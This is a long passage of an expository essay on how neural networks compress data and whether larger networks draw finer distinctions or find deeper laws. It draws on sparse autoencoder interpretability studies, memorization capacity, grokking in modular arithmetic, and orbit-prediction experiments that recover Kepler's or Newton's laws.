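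### Working backwards from the evidence

A model can also be longer than the program that produced its data because it has to work backwards from that data. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gives the example of a murder mystery. The author can choose the murderer first and then invent the clues, while a reader who wants to predict the murderer's name has to infer it from the clues.

Finzi and colleagues built two versions of this problem. In the harder one, the program that made the data took a random row of 32 cells and ran rule 30 for four steps. The network then had to predict the result one cell at a time, with the first h cells of the starting row hidden, where h ranged from 0 to 5. A good predictor can use the part of the result already revealed to narrow down the hidden cells. The networks' error settled at h bits, the lowest possible, but the compute needed to reach it grew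 exponentially with h. This is what we would expect if the networks tested every possible combination of hidden cells, of which there are 32 when h is 5. Epiplexity also grew with h.

The easier version used sequences of 512 symbols drawn from an alphabet of eight. A table gave the probability of each symbol following each other symbol, and the researchers hid the table's entries for h of the symbols. A network could read the visible probabilities directly, but it had to estimate the hidden ones by counting earlier transitions in the sequence. The program that produced the sequences did no estimation. The networks learned to read the table first and to count later, and their final error matched the lowest that the two methods can achieve together. Epiplexity was higher when the networks needed both methods than when the table was complete or entirely hidden.

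Based on these results, the researchers conjecture that there is no general limit to how much longer an observer's best program can be than the program that generated the data. The networks learned a method of inference that wasn't in the generating program, but they didn't find a deeper law. In the harder version, the law was rule 30 throughout, and extra compute let the networks reason backwards from its effects.

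### Laws that take too long to use

In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett proposed measuring how much computation it takes to get from a short description to the thing it describes. The *logical depth* of a string is the number of steps that a nearly shortest program takes to print it. (The definition allows "nearly" so that a difference of a bit or two in program length doesn't determine the depth.) A string of coin tosses is shallow, because its shortest program contains the string and prints it. A string that repeats 0001 is shallow too. A deep string has a short program that takes a very long time to run, and no quick program that is almost as short.

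The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes, and a short program could play perfectly by following every possible game to its end. That program is, in a sense, a complete theory of chess, but nobody could use it to choose an opening move within a lifetime. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, uses networks with tens of millions of parameters. Finzi and colleagues treat this as another case in which a long model replaces a calculation too long to carry out.

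The pseudorandom string presents the opposite difficulty. It is logically shallow, because the generator prints it quickly once we have the seed, but the seed is hard to find, so a learner needs more compute to search for it. In chess, the perfect method is easy to write down, but a learner lacks the compute to use it. *Witness Complexity of Short Descriptions* (2026) describes strings whose short descriptions can't be expanded in polynomial time unless P = NP, meaning that every puzzle with a quickly checkable solution also has a quick way to find one. Most experts believe that P = NP is false, but nobody has proved it. Without assuming that it is false, the paper shows only that expanding some short descriptions takes work proportional to the length of the result.

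A scientist can sometimes do a long calculation once and save the results. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) gives the example of programs that simulate particle collisions. The equations imply the patterns in the collisions, but running the simulation puts those patterns into a form that a learner with less time can use. The same paper suggests that a quick approximate model may discard only details that later analysis couldn't have used. In exchange for speed, the learner then has to allow for a larger model and some coarse-graining.

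### When the shortage is memory or precision

More steps don't always help a learner that has too little memory. In the *parity* problem, a secret rule picks out some of the positions in a string of n bits. Each example is a random string, labeled with whether the number of 1s in those positions is odd or even. For n = 100, the rule takes only 100 bits to write down, and a learner that can store a little over 100 examples, or about 10,000 bits, can find the rule by solving equations. But Ran Raz proved in 2018 that a learner whose memory grows more slowly than n² needs exponentially many examples.

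Parity also shows how coarse-graining can hide a rule. If a learner drops even one of the secret positions from its record of each string, odd and even become equally likely given what is left. No amount of searching through those records will find the rule, because the learner needs more detail about each string.

A related limit affects *chaotic* systems, in which tiny differences grow exponentially. Finzi and colleagues trained a language model on the Lorenz equations, three short equations whose solutions trace a shape like a butterfly's wings. The model received the starting point to ten bits per coordinate, or 30 bits in total, and had to predict the position after small errors had grown by a factor of e (about 2.7) thirty times over. That growth uses up about 43 bits of precision. The model predicted the position no better with the starting point than without it, but it learned the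 butterfly shape quite accurately. A faster computer couldn't have recovered the exact path from those 30 bits, though a learner given a more precise starting point could have followed the path for longer.

### What each resource can do

In the table below, "proved" covers mathematical results, including some that follow directly from a definition. "Conjecture" covers expectations based on examples, experiments or plausible assumptions.

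| More of this resource | Effect on coarse-graining | Effect on structural compression |
|---|---|---|
| Representation budget | Proved: the lowest achievable error never rises, and extra bits are useless once the learner has a sufficient summary. Conjecture: in most real tasks, categories get finer but each extra bit helps less. | Proved: one missing bit can hide a rule completely, as in parity. Conjecture: finer records usually lead to deeper laws. |
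| Model budget | Proved: the smallest category that the learner can describe around its data never gets larger. Conjecture: a tight budget makes learners merge cases, as in Harwood's grid game. | Proved: the shortest available two-part code never gets longer, and it stops shrinking once the model contains all the structure. |
| Search steps | Proved: the best grouping found never gets worse, if the learner keeps its best result. Conjecture: better search often moves the boundaries between categories without making them finer, as in Rose's experiment. | Proved: the shortest description found never gets longer, if the learner keeps its best result. Proved if secure pseudorandom generators exist: some short rules remain out of reach of every polynomial-time search. Conjecture: more search finds deeper laws in natural data. |
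| Running steps | Conjecture: a learner with enough time replaces objects such as gliders with a detailed simulation. | Proved: S_T + H_T never rises, while S_T alone can rise or fall. Conjecture: for natural data, S_T usually rises. |

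## Do larger networks draw finer distinctions?

To answer this for real networks, we need a way to find the concepts inside them. A network is made of *neurons*, units that each calculate one number from their inputs and pass it on. When a language model reads a token, each layer of neurons produces a list of these numbers, called the layer's *activations*. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so we can't count concepts by counting neurons. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a small language model at the AI company Anthropic and found a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

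They use a simple example to explain why training might produce such a neuron. Suppose a neuron can only be on or off, and the network meets four equally likely situations, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron comes on only for A, the network predicts that token perfectly but has to guess among three in the other situations, which leaves an average uncertainty of 1.19 bits. If it comes on for both A and B, the network always has to guess between two tokens, and the uncertainty is 1 bit. Because the neuron has only two states, it has to coarse-grain the four situations, and training favours the second grouping even if A and B have nothing else in common.

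A large layer can also represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own *direction*, a particular pattern of activity across many neurons. Two neurons, for instance, have room for three directions at 120 degrees to one another. The directions overlap, so concepts that are active together interfere slightly, but this does little harm if only a few are active at a time. Researchers call this arrangement *superposition* and the directions *features*.

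### How a sparse autoencoder works

A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that researchers train to undo the mixing. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the language model on a large amount of text and record the activations x of one layer at each token.
2. For each of F possible features, calculate a strength f_i(x) from the activations, and replace any negative value with zero.
3. Rebuild the activations by adding up the features in proportion to their strengths: x̂ = b + Σ f_i(x) d_i. Here d_i is the direction of feature i, with a length of one, and b is a constant.
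4. Adjust the autoencoder to make ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i(x) as small as possible. The first term is the error in rebuilding x, and the second is a penalty on the strengths.
5. Read the passages that activate each feature most strongly, and work out what they have in common.

The penalty drives most strengths to zero, so a few features have to account for each token. The list of all F features is the autoencoder's *dictionary*. The researcher chooses both F and λ.

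Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer language model with 512 neurons and trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features on it. One feature responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up only 0.13% of the tokens in the text, but 81% of the tokens on which this feature was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. When the researchers removed the feature from the activations, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text, so the model was using the feature. The neuron that matched it best responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

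### One feature becomes several

Larger dictionaries also contained more specific features. For example, the dictionary with 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing computer files as strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. The one with 4,096 had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. Of the three, one responded mainly to letters and another to digits, while the third responded to strings that decode into ordinary text. Bricken and colleagues call this *feature splitting*.

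The split between letters and digits makes sense for a model that predicts the next token. The software that divides text into tokens would have joined two neighbouring digits into one token, so a single-digit token can't come just before another digit. The model therefore has to make slightly different predictions after a digit than after a letter.

Feature splitting looks much like the splitting of Rose's clusters as the temperature fell. For example, a small dictionary had a feature for the word "the" in mathematical prose, which made words such as "denominator" and "remainder" more likely. A larger dictionary had one for "the" in writing about machine learning, which did the same for "dataset" and "classifier". But feature splitting doesn't produce a neat tree, because the features of one dictionary can both split and merge to form those of the next.

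Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's commercial language model. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on its middle layer. A single San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of features for earthquakes, with nothing similar in the corresponding part of the smallest. So a larger dictionary can add new concepts as well as divide old ones.

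### Whose budget is growing?

Neither study made the language model larger, so these results don't show that larger networks have finer concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet had the same parameters throughout, and only the autoencoder grew. The size of a dictionary measures how much detail the researcher's description can hold, which may be more or less than the network uses.

Templeton and colleagues found that Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London and name dozens of streets in many of them. Yet even in their largest dictionary, they could find features for only about 60% of the boroughs. The model could therefore tell apart boroughs that had no separate features in the dictionary.

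Whether a concept got its own feature depended heavily on how often it appeared in the text. Roughly, a dictionary with N working features had an even chance of including a concept that made up one in N tokens. (Only about 12 million of the 34 million features in the largest dictionary ever became active in a large sample of text.) By this rule, finding a feature for something mentioned once in a billion tokens would take about a billion working features. A smaller dictionary might still represent the concept through a combination of other features. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

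We could still learn something about the network from splitting if a larger dictionary always revealed distinctions that the network already made. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an ideal set of "true features", which an unlimited dictionary would find and smaller ones would only summarise. But a January 2024 update in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's researchers publish this work, reported no clear evidence for true features. It left open whether features are "just a pragmatically useful abstraction".

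Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested the conjecture by moving features between dictionaries, using eight for GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, and two for Google's Gemma 2 2B. If adding a feature from a larger dictionary to a smaller one reduced the error in rebuilding the activations, the feature carried new information. If the error rose, the feature usually duplicated information already in the smaller dictionary. Of the 1,536 features in one GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in a dictionary half the size, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure".

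Many of the other features turned out to be combinations. Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, for red, green, blue, circle, square and triangle. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination of colour and shape, such as "blue square". The penalty on strengths favours the larger dictionary, because it needs only one active feature for each shape instead of two. Both dictionaries distinguish the same nine coloured shapes, although the larger one's categories look finer.

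The researchers trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions in one of the GPT-2 dictionaries to see how common such combinations were. It had to rebuild each direction from a few of 2,304 more basic ones, and used four on average. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. GPT-4o-mini, another language model, was given descriptions of a feature's parts and five possible features. It picked the right feature 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

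The parts accounted for only about 55% of the variation in the directions, so the Einstein feature could also contain information that is specific to Einstein. Still, the experiment shows that a very specific feature can consist largely of broad ones. We can't tell how many distinctions a network makes by counting its specific features. Leask and colleagues conclude that the right dictionary size depends on the researcher's task.

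### Choosing a dictionary by description length

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose a less arbitrary way to choose. They treat the autoencoder as a two-part code in which the dictionary is the model, and for each token the researcher stores only which features are active and how strongly. If L features are active out of D, and each strength takes B bits, the number of bits per token is at most about

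L(B + log₂ D)

A larger dictionary usually means that fewer features are active at once, but it takes more bits to say which they are.

For a published GPT-2 autoencoder with 25,000 features, of which about 65 are active on each token, this comes to 1,405 bits at 7 bits per strength. Storing the layer's 768 activations directly at the same precision would take 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, a dictionary could have a separate feature for every possible text of 128 tokens. Only one feature would be active for each text, but identifying it would take about 2,000 bits. (Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993, apparently because they multiplied by 7 where their formula adds it.) The dictionary would also be impossibly long. The comparison slightly favors the autoencoder, because the autoencoder captures only 93% of the variation in the activations, while the other two codes lose nothing.

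We can use the same approach to decide when to split features. Suppose "blue" and "square" each apply to 10% of inputs. One dictionary has a feature for each. Another has three features: "blue but not square", "square but not blue" and "blue square". If we encode every feature separately and ignore the strengths, whether the split is worthwhile depends on how often the two properties occur together.

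| Inputs that are both blue and square | Average active features: two-feature dictionary | Average active features: three-feature dictionary | Bits per input: two-feature dictionary | Bits per input: three-feature dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (the properties are independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 8% (they usually occur together) | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

The three-feature dictionary always has fewer active features, so a researcher who looks only at sparsity will prefer it. But it has a shorter description length only when blue things are often square. "Blue square" is then a useful category because it captures a regularity in the inputs. When the properties are independent, it repeats information already given by the two broader features.

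Ayonrinde and colleagues also tried the method on images of handwritten digits, comparing autoencoders that rebuilt the images equally well. The best features, which gave the shortest description, were neither the finest nor the coarsest. They looked like pen strokes, each of which could appear in several digits. Autoencoders with more features, but fewer active at once, had features that resembled whole digits from the training images. Those with fewer features, but more active at once, had features that looked like small fragments or vague blurs.

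This result may not extend to language models. Bricken and colleagues had earlier tried to identify good dictionaries by measuring total information, but the measure didn't generally match their judgement of which features made sense. Some dictionaries with hundreds of active features per token scored well just because they rebuilt the activations accurately. Setting the reconstruction error in advance, as Ayonrinde and colleagues do, should help, but they trained their own autoencoders only on the digits. Their method also selects a description of whatever data or network the researcher supplies, so it can't by itself show what happens when the network grows.

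### Comparing networks of different sizes

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared more than 40 language models with between 300 million and 72 billion parameters to test whether they group words as people do. The test used 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds, from psychology experiments of the 1970s. For each model, the researchers took the list of numbers that represents each word and used a standard algorithm to sort similar lists into groups. They then scored how well the groups matched the human categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

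The models' best layers scored about 0.55 on average. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size. In English, scores showed no overall trend with model size or computation per token. But when the researchers translated the words into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian, larger models agreed better with the human categories. The researchers suggest this is because the larger models were more likely to have seen enough text in those languages.

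Agreement with human categories didn't fall in any of the five languages as networks grew. We would expect it to fall if networks used those categories only because they had too little room for detail. The result is evidence against the idea that large networks abandon familiar categories, but the models also differed in design and training data, so it is hard to isolate the effect of size.

The experiment can't show whether the larger models also had finer categories. The researchers set the number of groups equal to the number of human categories, so a network would not score higher for distinguishing robins from sparrows especially well. Another test looked within categories. For example, people rate robins as more typical birds than penguins, so the test checked whether a model's representation of "robin" was closer to "bird" than its representation of "penguin" was. Most models matched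 people only weakly, and their design seemed to matter more than their size. But this test doesn't measure how finely a network distinguishes things, because a network can tell robins from penguins without agreeing with people about which is the more typical bird.

Shani and colleagues also conclude that language models compress more aggressively than people and lose meaning as a result. They score a set of categories by the bits needed for the labels plus the spread of the items within each category, and the models' groups score better than the human ones. However, they measured the spread using the network's own distances, and the sorting algorithm is designed to minimise that spread. The people in the original experiments weren't trying to minimise it, so the models' groups had an advantage.

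Shani and colleagues also followed one model, OLMo-7B, through 57 stages of training. Its agreement with human categories rose from almost nothing to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 steps. It improved only gradually over the next 400,000, while the layer that agreed best moved from the 29th to the 23rd. So most of the broad categories appeared early, and much of the later change was in where the network represented them.

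The best evidence that larger networks draw more distinctions comes from what they learn. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, treat a language model as the first part of a two-part code and use Kolmogorov's structure function to predict what it will learn as its model budget grows. It should learn rules of grammar first, because they apply to nearly every sentence and storing them shortens the description most. Common facts should come next, followed by rarer ones.

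They tested this by training models of different sizes on artificial facts about individuals, some of whom appeared far more often than others. They divided the facts into four groups by frequency. Small models learned only the most frequent group, and larger models learned the others one after another as size increased. Each model had a threshold frequency below which it failed to learn a fact and made up an answer instead, even if it had seen the fact many times. More training would not have helped much, because they had already trained the models thoroughly.

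In this experiment, larger networks did draw finer distinctions. A network that hasn't learned where two obscure people were born can only guess from what is common among people in general, so it treats them as the same for that question. A larger network can tell them apart. But the extra capacity went mainly to rare cases, since knowledge of the most common ones had stopped improving at a smaller size.

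A calculation with invented numbers shows why the gains continue but each takes more storage than the last. Suppose there are a million facts, and the second most common comes up half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. (Word frequencies roughly follow this pattern, known as Zipf's law.) A network that stores the 1,000 most common facts will have the relevant one 52% of the time. Storing 10,000 raises this to 68%, and storing 100,000 raises it to 84%. Each tenfold increase in storage adds the same 16 percentage points, all from facts rarer than those already stored.

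This closely resembles how rarer concepts appeared when Templeton and colleagues added features to their dictionaries. The same pattern can therefore come from a larger network or from a larger dictionary applied to the same network. Pan and colleagues can attribute it to the network because they measured its answers directly, without an autoencoder.

To test directly whether features get finer, researchers would train autoencoders on small and large networks that had learned from the same text. None of these autoencoder studies did that. Researchers would also need to try several dictionary sizes on each network and see how far the features keep splitting before the extra ones stop improving predictions. If the larger network has more concepts, each feature in a dictionary of fixed size has to cover more of them, so the larger network could appear to have coarser concepts.

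Researchers would also need to compare networks of the same size. Bricken and colleagues trained two small language models that differed only in their random starting points, and matched each feature in one with the most similar feature in the other. The typical correlation between matched features was 0.72, so the two sets of features differed even though the models were the same size.

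## Do larger networks find deeper laws?

Pan and colleagues' larger networks learned rarer facts, but a network can store any number of separate facts without finding a rule behind them. It can even be argued that larger networks should find fewer laws, because they have room to store the answers instead. Suppose a network has to learn addition on a circle of 113 numbers, where counting past 112 starts again at 0, so that 100 + 50 = 37. The full table has 12,769 sums, and each answer takes about 6.8 bits, so storing the table takes about 87,000 bits. The rule is much shorter: add the two numbers, and subtract 113 if the total is above 112. A network with room for a million bits can store the table, but one with room for 20,000 can't get every sum right unless it finds something like the rule.

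An opposing argument is that a larger network has more parameters to adjust, which gives training more ways to find a rule. The network's size limits how long its model can be, but the model can be shorter than that limit. If training also favours simple models, a large network could settle on a short rule where a small one gets stuck with a clumsy approximation.

Adding parameters increases the model budget and also changes the search, so reasoning alone can't tell us which effect is stronger.

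### What happens when storage runs out

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much a network can store. They trained small language models on random strings, which contain no patterns, so a network could predict them only by storing them. They counted the amount stored as the number of bits that the trained network's predictions saved in encoding the strings. As they added more strings, this amount rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the memory used for each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra memory held no information about the data.

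At this rate, a model with 8 billion parameters can store about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size trained on about 7 terabytes of text, roughly 2,000 times as much.

They then trained networks on real text, which has patterns to find. To separate memory from general knowledge, they counted as memorised only what a reference model trained on more text couldn't also supply. When the dataset was small enough to fit in the network, the network stored it and predicted new text badly. Its predictions got worse as the dataset approached the network's capacity, then improved quickly once the dataset exceeded it, a pattern called *double descent*. With the largest datasets, the networks completed passages from their training text word for word no more often than passages they had never seen, so even a perfect completion didn't show that a network had stored the passage.

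Morris and colleagues suggest that a network that can no longer store each example separately has to share information between examples. The timing fits this argument from lack of room well, but they offer it only as a theory. A network can also share information through either kind of abstraction. It might find a rule of grammar that generates many sentences, or it might treat two rare surnames as interchangeable. Either would improve its predictions for new text, and we can't tell which happened by counting bits.

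For a fixed amount of text, a larger network reaches this point later or not at all. But laboratories usually train larger networks on more text.

### Why the pressure doesn't ease as language models grow

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) studies networks trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, which is roughly the most efficient use of a fixed amount of training compute. A typical network of this kind needs about 2.9 bits to encode each token, so the text comes to about 58 bits per parameter. That is 16 times what a parameter can store by Morris and colleagues' measurement, and the ratio stays about the same from a hundred million parameters to ten billion. On this rough calculation, a larger network trained efficiently has to find regularities just as much as a small one does.

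The paper itself proves an upper limit on the *generalisation gap*, the difference between how well a network predicts its training text and how well it would predict new text. For a compressed copy of the network, the limit is approximately

gap ≤ C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + Q

C is the compressed length of the network divided by the number of training tokens, and V is the vocabulary size. Σ measures how much the network's error varies from token to token, and Q is the accuracy lost in compression. In a typical case, the limit is about 2.6 bits per token. This is nearly as large as the network's error on its training text, but far below the 15.6 bits per token for random guessing among 50,000 tokens.

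Finzi and colleagues calculated the limit for Pythia, a family of open language models of different sizes. If every parameter takes a fixed four bits, C doesn't change with size. The limit still tightened for larger models, because their errors varied less and compression harmed them less.

A different way of measuring the information in a network suggests that C also falls. A sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes each token using the current network, and then both train their networks on that token. By the end, the receiver has both the text and the trained network. The total number of bits sent, minus the bits needed to encode the same text with the finished network, is an upper estimate of the information in the network. In the Pythia models, this estimate grew roughly as the square root of the number of parameters. At that rate, a network ten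 times larger, trained on ten times as much text, would contain about three times as much information, or about a third as much per token.

We would expect this if larger networks found rules that covered more cases, but also if they had learned the common patterns early and most of the extra text repeated them. The estimated total still rises with size, whereas a network that replaced many special rules with one deeper law might need less information in total.

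The limit on the generalisation gap is even weaker evidence. A network that gives every token the same probability has no gap, because it does equally badly on training text and new text. The proof also covers only the next token after passages in the training text. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that their argument doesn't explain why the networks contain little information, because it takes the shape of the training curve as given.

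### From a table to a rule

Researchers can't easily tell which rules a network has found in ordinary text, because nobody has a full list of the rules of English. *Modular arithmetic*, which is arithmetic on a circle, has a known rule, so they can check whether a network has found it.

In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues trained small networks on part of a table like the one with 113 numbers and tested them on the rest. The networks soon got nearly all the training examples right but did badly on the others. After much more training, they abruptly began to get the others right too, which the researchers called *grokking*. According to *ILDR* (2026), this can happen thousands of training steps after the error on the training examples has stopped falling.

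Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how such a network adds. It turns the numbers into angles, as a clock does. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is one full turn and 60 degrees more, so the answer is 2. The network doesn't add the angles directly. It stores the sine and cosine of each, then combines them using identities from school trigonometry:

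cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

It then scores every possible answer by cos(A + B − C), where C is the angle of that answer. The highest score is 1, when C matches A + B. On our clock, the answers 1 and 3 would score 0.87, which is close to the right answer's score. But if the network repeats the calculation with every angle multiplied by five and adds the two scores, the right answer gets 2 and no other answer gets more than 1. The networks that learned modular addition combined several multiples in this way.

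This method discards detail by treating 9 + 5 and 8 + 6 as the same case, because both end at 60 degrees. It can also generate every entry in the table, including those missing from the network's training data.

Nanda and colleagues explain the change with an argument much like the two-part code. A network that memorises has to store more for each new training example, while the trigonometric rule stays the same length. The networks are trained with *weight decay*, which steadily shrinks every parameter that doesn't help reduce the error. Training finds the table of stored answers first because it is easier to reach. Once the rule works, those answers add little, and weight decay removes them.

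If this explanation is right, the network should get simpler during the change. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) use rate-distortion theory to measure a network's complexity, as distinct from its capacity. A network with room for a million bits may contain a model that takes only a few thousand to describe. They explain grokking by how this complexity changes as a network moves from memorising to generalising.

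Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, tracked a simpler quantity, the overall size of the parameter values, in networks learning modular arithmetic. This size fell steadily throughout the transition. The result is consistent with the explanation, but it doesn't measure description length directly, because small numbers don't always take fewer bits to write down than large ones.

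### How size changes the route to the rule

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, varied network size while keeping the task the same. They mainly used division on a circle with a prime number of points, training each network on half of the division table and testing it on the other half. With 113 points, memorising the training answers would take about 43,000 bits. Their networks could store about 0.785 bits per parameter, so one would need about 55,000 parameters to memorise the answers. Morris and colleagues measured a much higher capacity, 3.6 bits per parameter, so capacity depends on a network's design and training.

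Networks much too small to memorise the answers did badly on both halves of the table, so lack of room did not force them to find the rule. The smallest networks that learned the task were only slightly below the size needed for memorising. A person can write the rule in one line, but a network has to build it from thousands of adjustable numbers, and very small networks never learned it.

Somewhat larger networks generalised immediately, without first memorising the training answers, even when they had room to store them all. Networks consistently memorised the answers first and generalised later only above a further size threshold.

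Song and Ye explain the threshold as a race between memorising the answers and finding the rule. They trained networks on random answers to measure how long memorisation alone takes, and found that it depends mainly on the share of the network's capacity the answers would fill. By their formula, memorisation takes about 3,100 passes through the data if the answers would fill half the capacity, but only 37 if they would fill a tenth. A large network therefore memorises the answers before it has time to find the rule.

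Larger networks also found the rule in fewer passes. A network with ten times as many parameters takes about a thirteenth as many passes to generalise, according to another of Song and Ye's fitted formulas. But each pass takes roughly ten times as much arithmetic, so the larger network saves only about a fifth of the total compute.

The race model predicted fairly well the network size at which grokking would begin. Across ten primes, the predicted and observed thresholds fell in almost exactly the same order, although grokking began at sizes about a third smaller than predicted. The fitted formulas also implied that for primes above about 168, no network of any size would consistently memorise first, because storing the table would take too long. In the experiments, some sizes still did so at 173, 181 and 191, but none did at 193, 197 or 199. With enough examples, even a large network may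 learn the rule without memorising the examples first.

Kataria also found that data mattered more than size. In 384 small networks, doubling the number of training examples made the networks generalise about four times sooner, while doubling their width made them generalise only about 1.2 times sooner. Kataria's networks had a simpler design than Song and Ye's, which may be why size helped them less.

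These results don't show that a larger network finds a *deeper* rule. The tables have one underlying rule, and the researchers measured how soon a network could answer new examples, not whether larger networks had a better method. Testing whether larger networks find deeper laws requires a problem with laws at different depths.

### The network that learned orbits

Kepler described the shapes and timing of planetary orbits, and Newton derived both from a force that also acts on falling apples. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would make the same step from Kepler's laws to Newton's.

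They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at regular intervals. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a token, so that a network could predict positions as a language model predicts words. The network was a transformer, the design behind most language models, with 109 million parameters. It predicted the orbits of new planets almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (R² is the share of the variation that predictions account for, so 1 is perfect). Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of that from assuming a planet hadn't moved.

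The researchers tested what the network had learned by *fine-tuning* it on new tasks, which means training a finished network a little further on a small new dataset. If the network already used Newton's account, it should quickly learn any simple quantity that depends on a planet's position, velocity and mass, and give similar answers for planets in similar states. Instead, it often gave similar answers for planets in very different states and different answers for planets in nearly the same state.

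They then tested the network on gravity directly by training it to predict the force on each planet. For our solar system, they gave it the true force at 1% of the points, and it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test with 10,000 solar systems, they used symbolic regression to search for an equation that fitted the network's predictions. Newton's law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search returned a different wrong equation for each of five samples. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance.

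A planet's path around a much heavier star hardly depends on the planet's mass, but the force on it does, so the orbits alone may not be enough to determine the force. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by including two true force values from every test system in the fine-tuning data. The masses are fixed within a system, so the network only had to learn how the force changed with distance. They also gave the true positions, velocities and masses to a simple method that estimates the force from the two most similar known cases. Symbolic regression on its predictions recovered Newton's law in all five samples. So the test was fair to a learner that had these quantities, but the network had to extract them from a list of positions.

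Another check used pairs of bodies with similar masses, so that both moved noticeably. It again produced a wrong law, in which force fell exponentially with distance.

A smaller test used three large language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions from each of five solar systems, with the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the remaining values. The prompts identified the positions as those of a planet orbiting the sun, but didn't identify the missing numbers as forces. Most of the predictions were poor, and none of the equations fitted to them was Newton's law. All three models had been trained on a great deal of text about Newton, so the test shows that such training doesn't guarantee that a model will recognise the law in numbers. Five systems is a small sample, and newer models have since replaced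 all three.

Vafa and colleagues found a clue to what networks learn instead by studying the board game Othello. They trained networks on lists of moves from 20 million games, and the networks almost always predicted legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the current board, it often produced a wrong board that had the same legal next moves as the real one. On other new tasks, the networks tended to give similar answers for different boards that allowed the same moves.

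This is coarse-graining by what comes immediately next, which is cruder than the causal states of computational mechanics. Those merge two pasts only if they lead to the same predictions for the whole future. Two Othello boards can allow the same moves now but different ones later. The networks can't have discarded this difference entirely, because they still predicted legal moves later in the game, but they made little use of it when they learned something new.

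### How a shorter view led to Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, repeated the orbit experiment in a simpler form and got a different result. They traced part of the original failure to the 7,000 bins, because the network had to learn from the data which bins were neighbours. They found that the best linear estimate of a planet's coordinates from the token representations in Vafa and colleagues' network had an R² of only 0.86. Calculating a force requires accurate distances, and this network represented positions only roughly.

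Making the network bigger didn't help much. In tests on simple waves, more training data and fewer bins each improved the map. Increasing the number of values that represent each bin stopped helping at about eight. With 7,000 bins, going from 32 values to 768 made little difference or made the map worse.

Liu and colleagues then gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, but small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. They fixed this by adding random errors to the earlier positions during training, so that the network learned to recover from its own mistakes. The network predicted orbits better than the versions that used bins, but it still didn't represent the force precisely.

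What finally changed the law was the number of past positions that the network could see. For small steps of time, Newton's laws give

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

To predict the next position from only the last two, a network needs to compute something very close to the acceleration, which depends on the force. Given 100 positions, it can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve.

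| Positions the network could see | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

These numbers come from *linear probes*, which estimate a quantity from a weighted sum of a network's activations. With two positions, the network represented Newton's force almost exactly, and with 100 it represented Kepler's ellipse. In both cases the network's design was general-purpose, unlike that of the programs built to search for equations.

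The limit that led to the deeper law was on how much of each orbit the network received as input, not on how much it could store. Longer inputs gave better predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many positions is less sensitive to error than a force calculated from two. Selecting a model for accuracy alone would therefore have favored Kepler's account.

This result calls for caution. The acceleration in the equation above is nearly a fixed weighted sum of three positions, so any network that predicts the next position well from the last two comes close to representing the acceleration. That can't fully explain the result, since the probes also recovered the strength of the force, which isn't a weighted sum of positions. But the researchers knew in advance that two positions were enough, and this was the most important clue.

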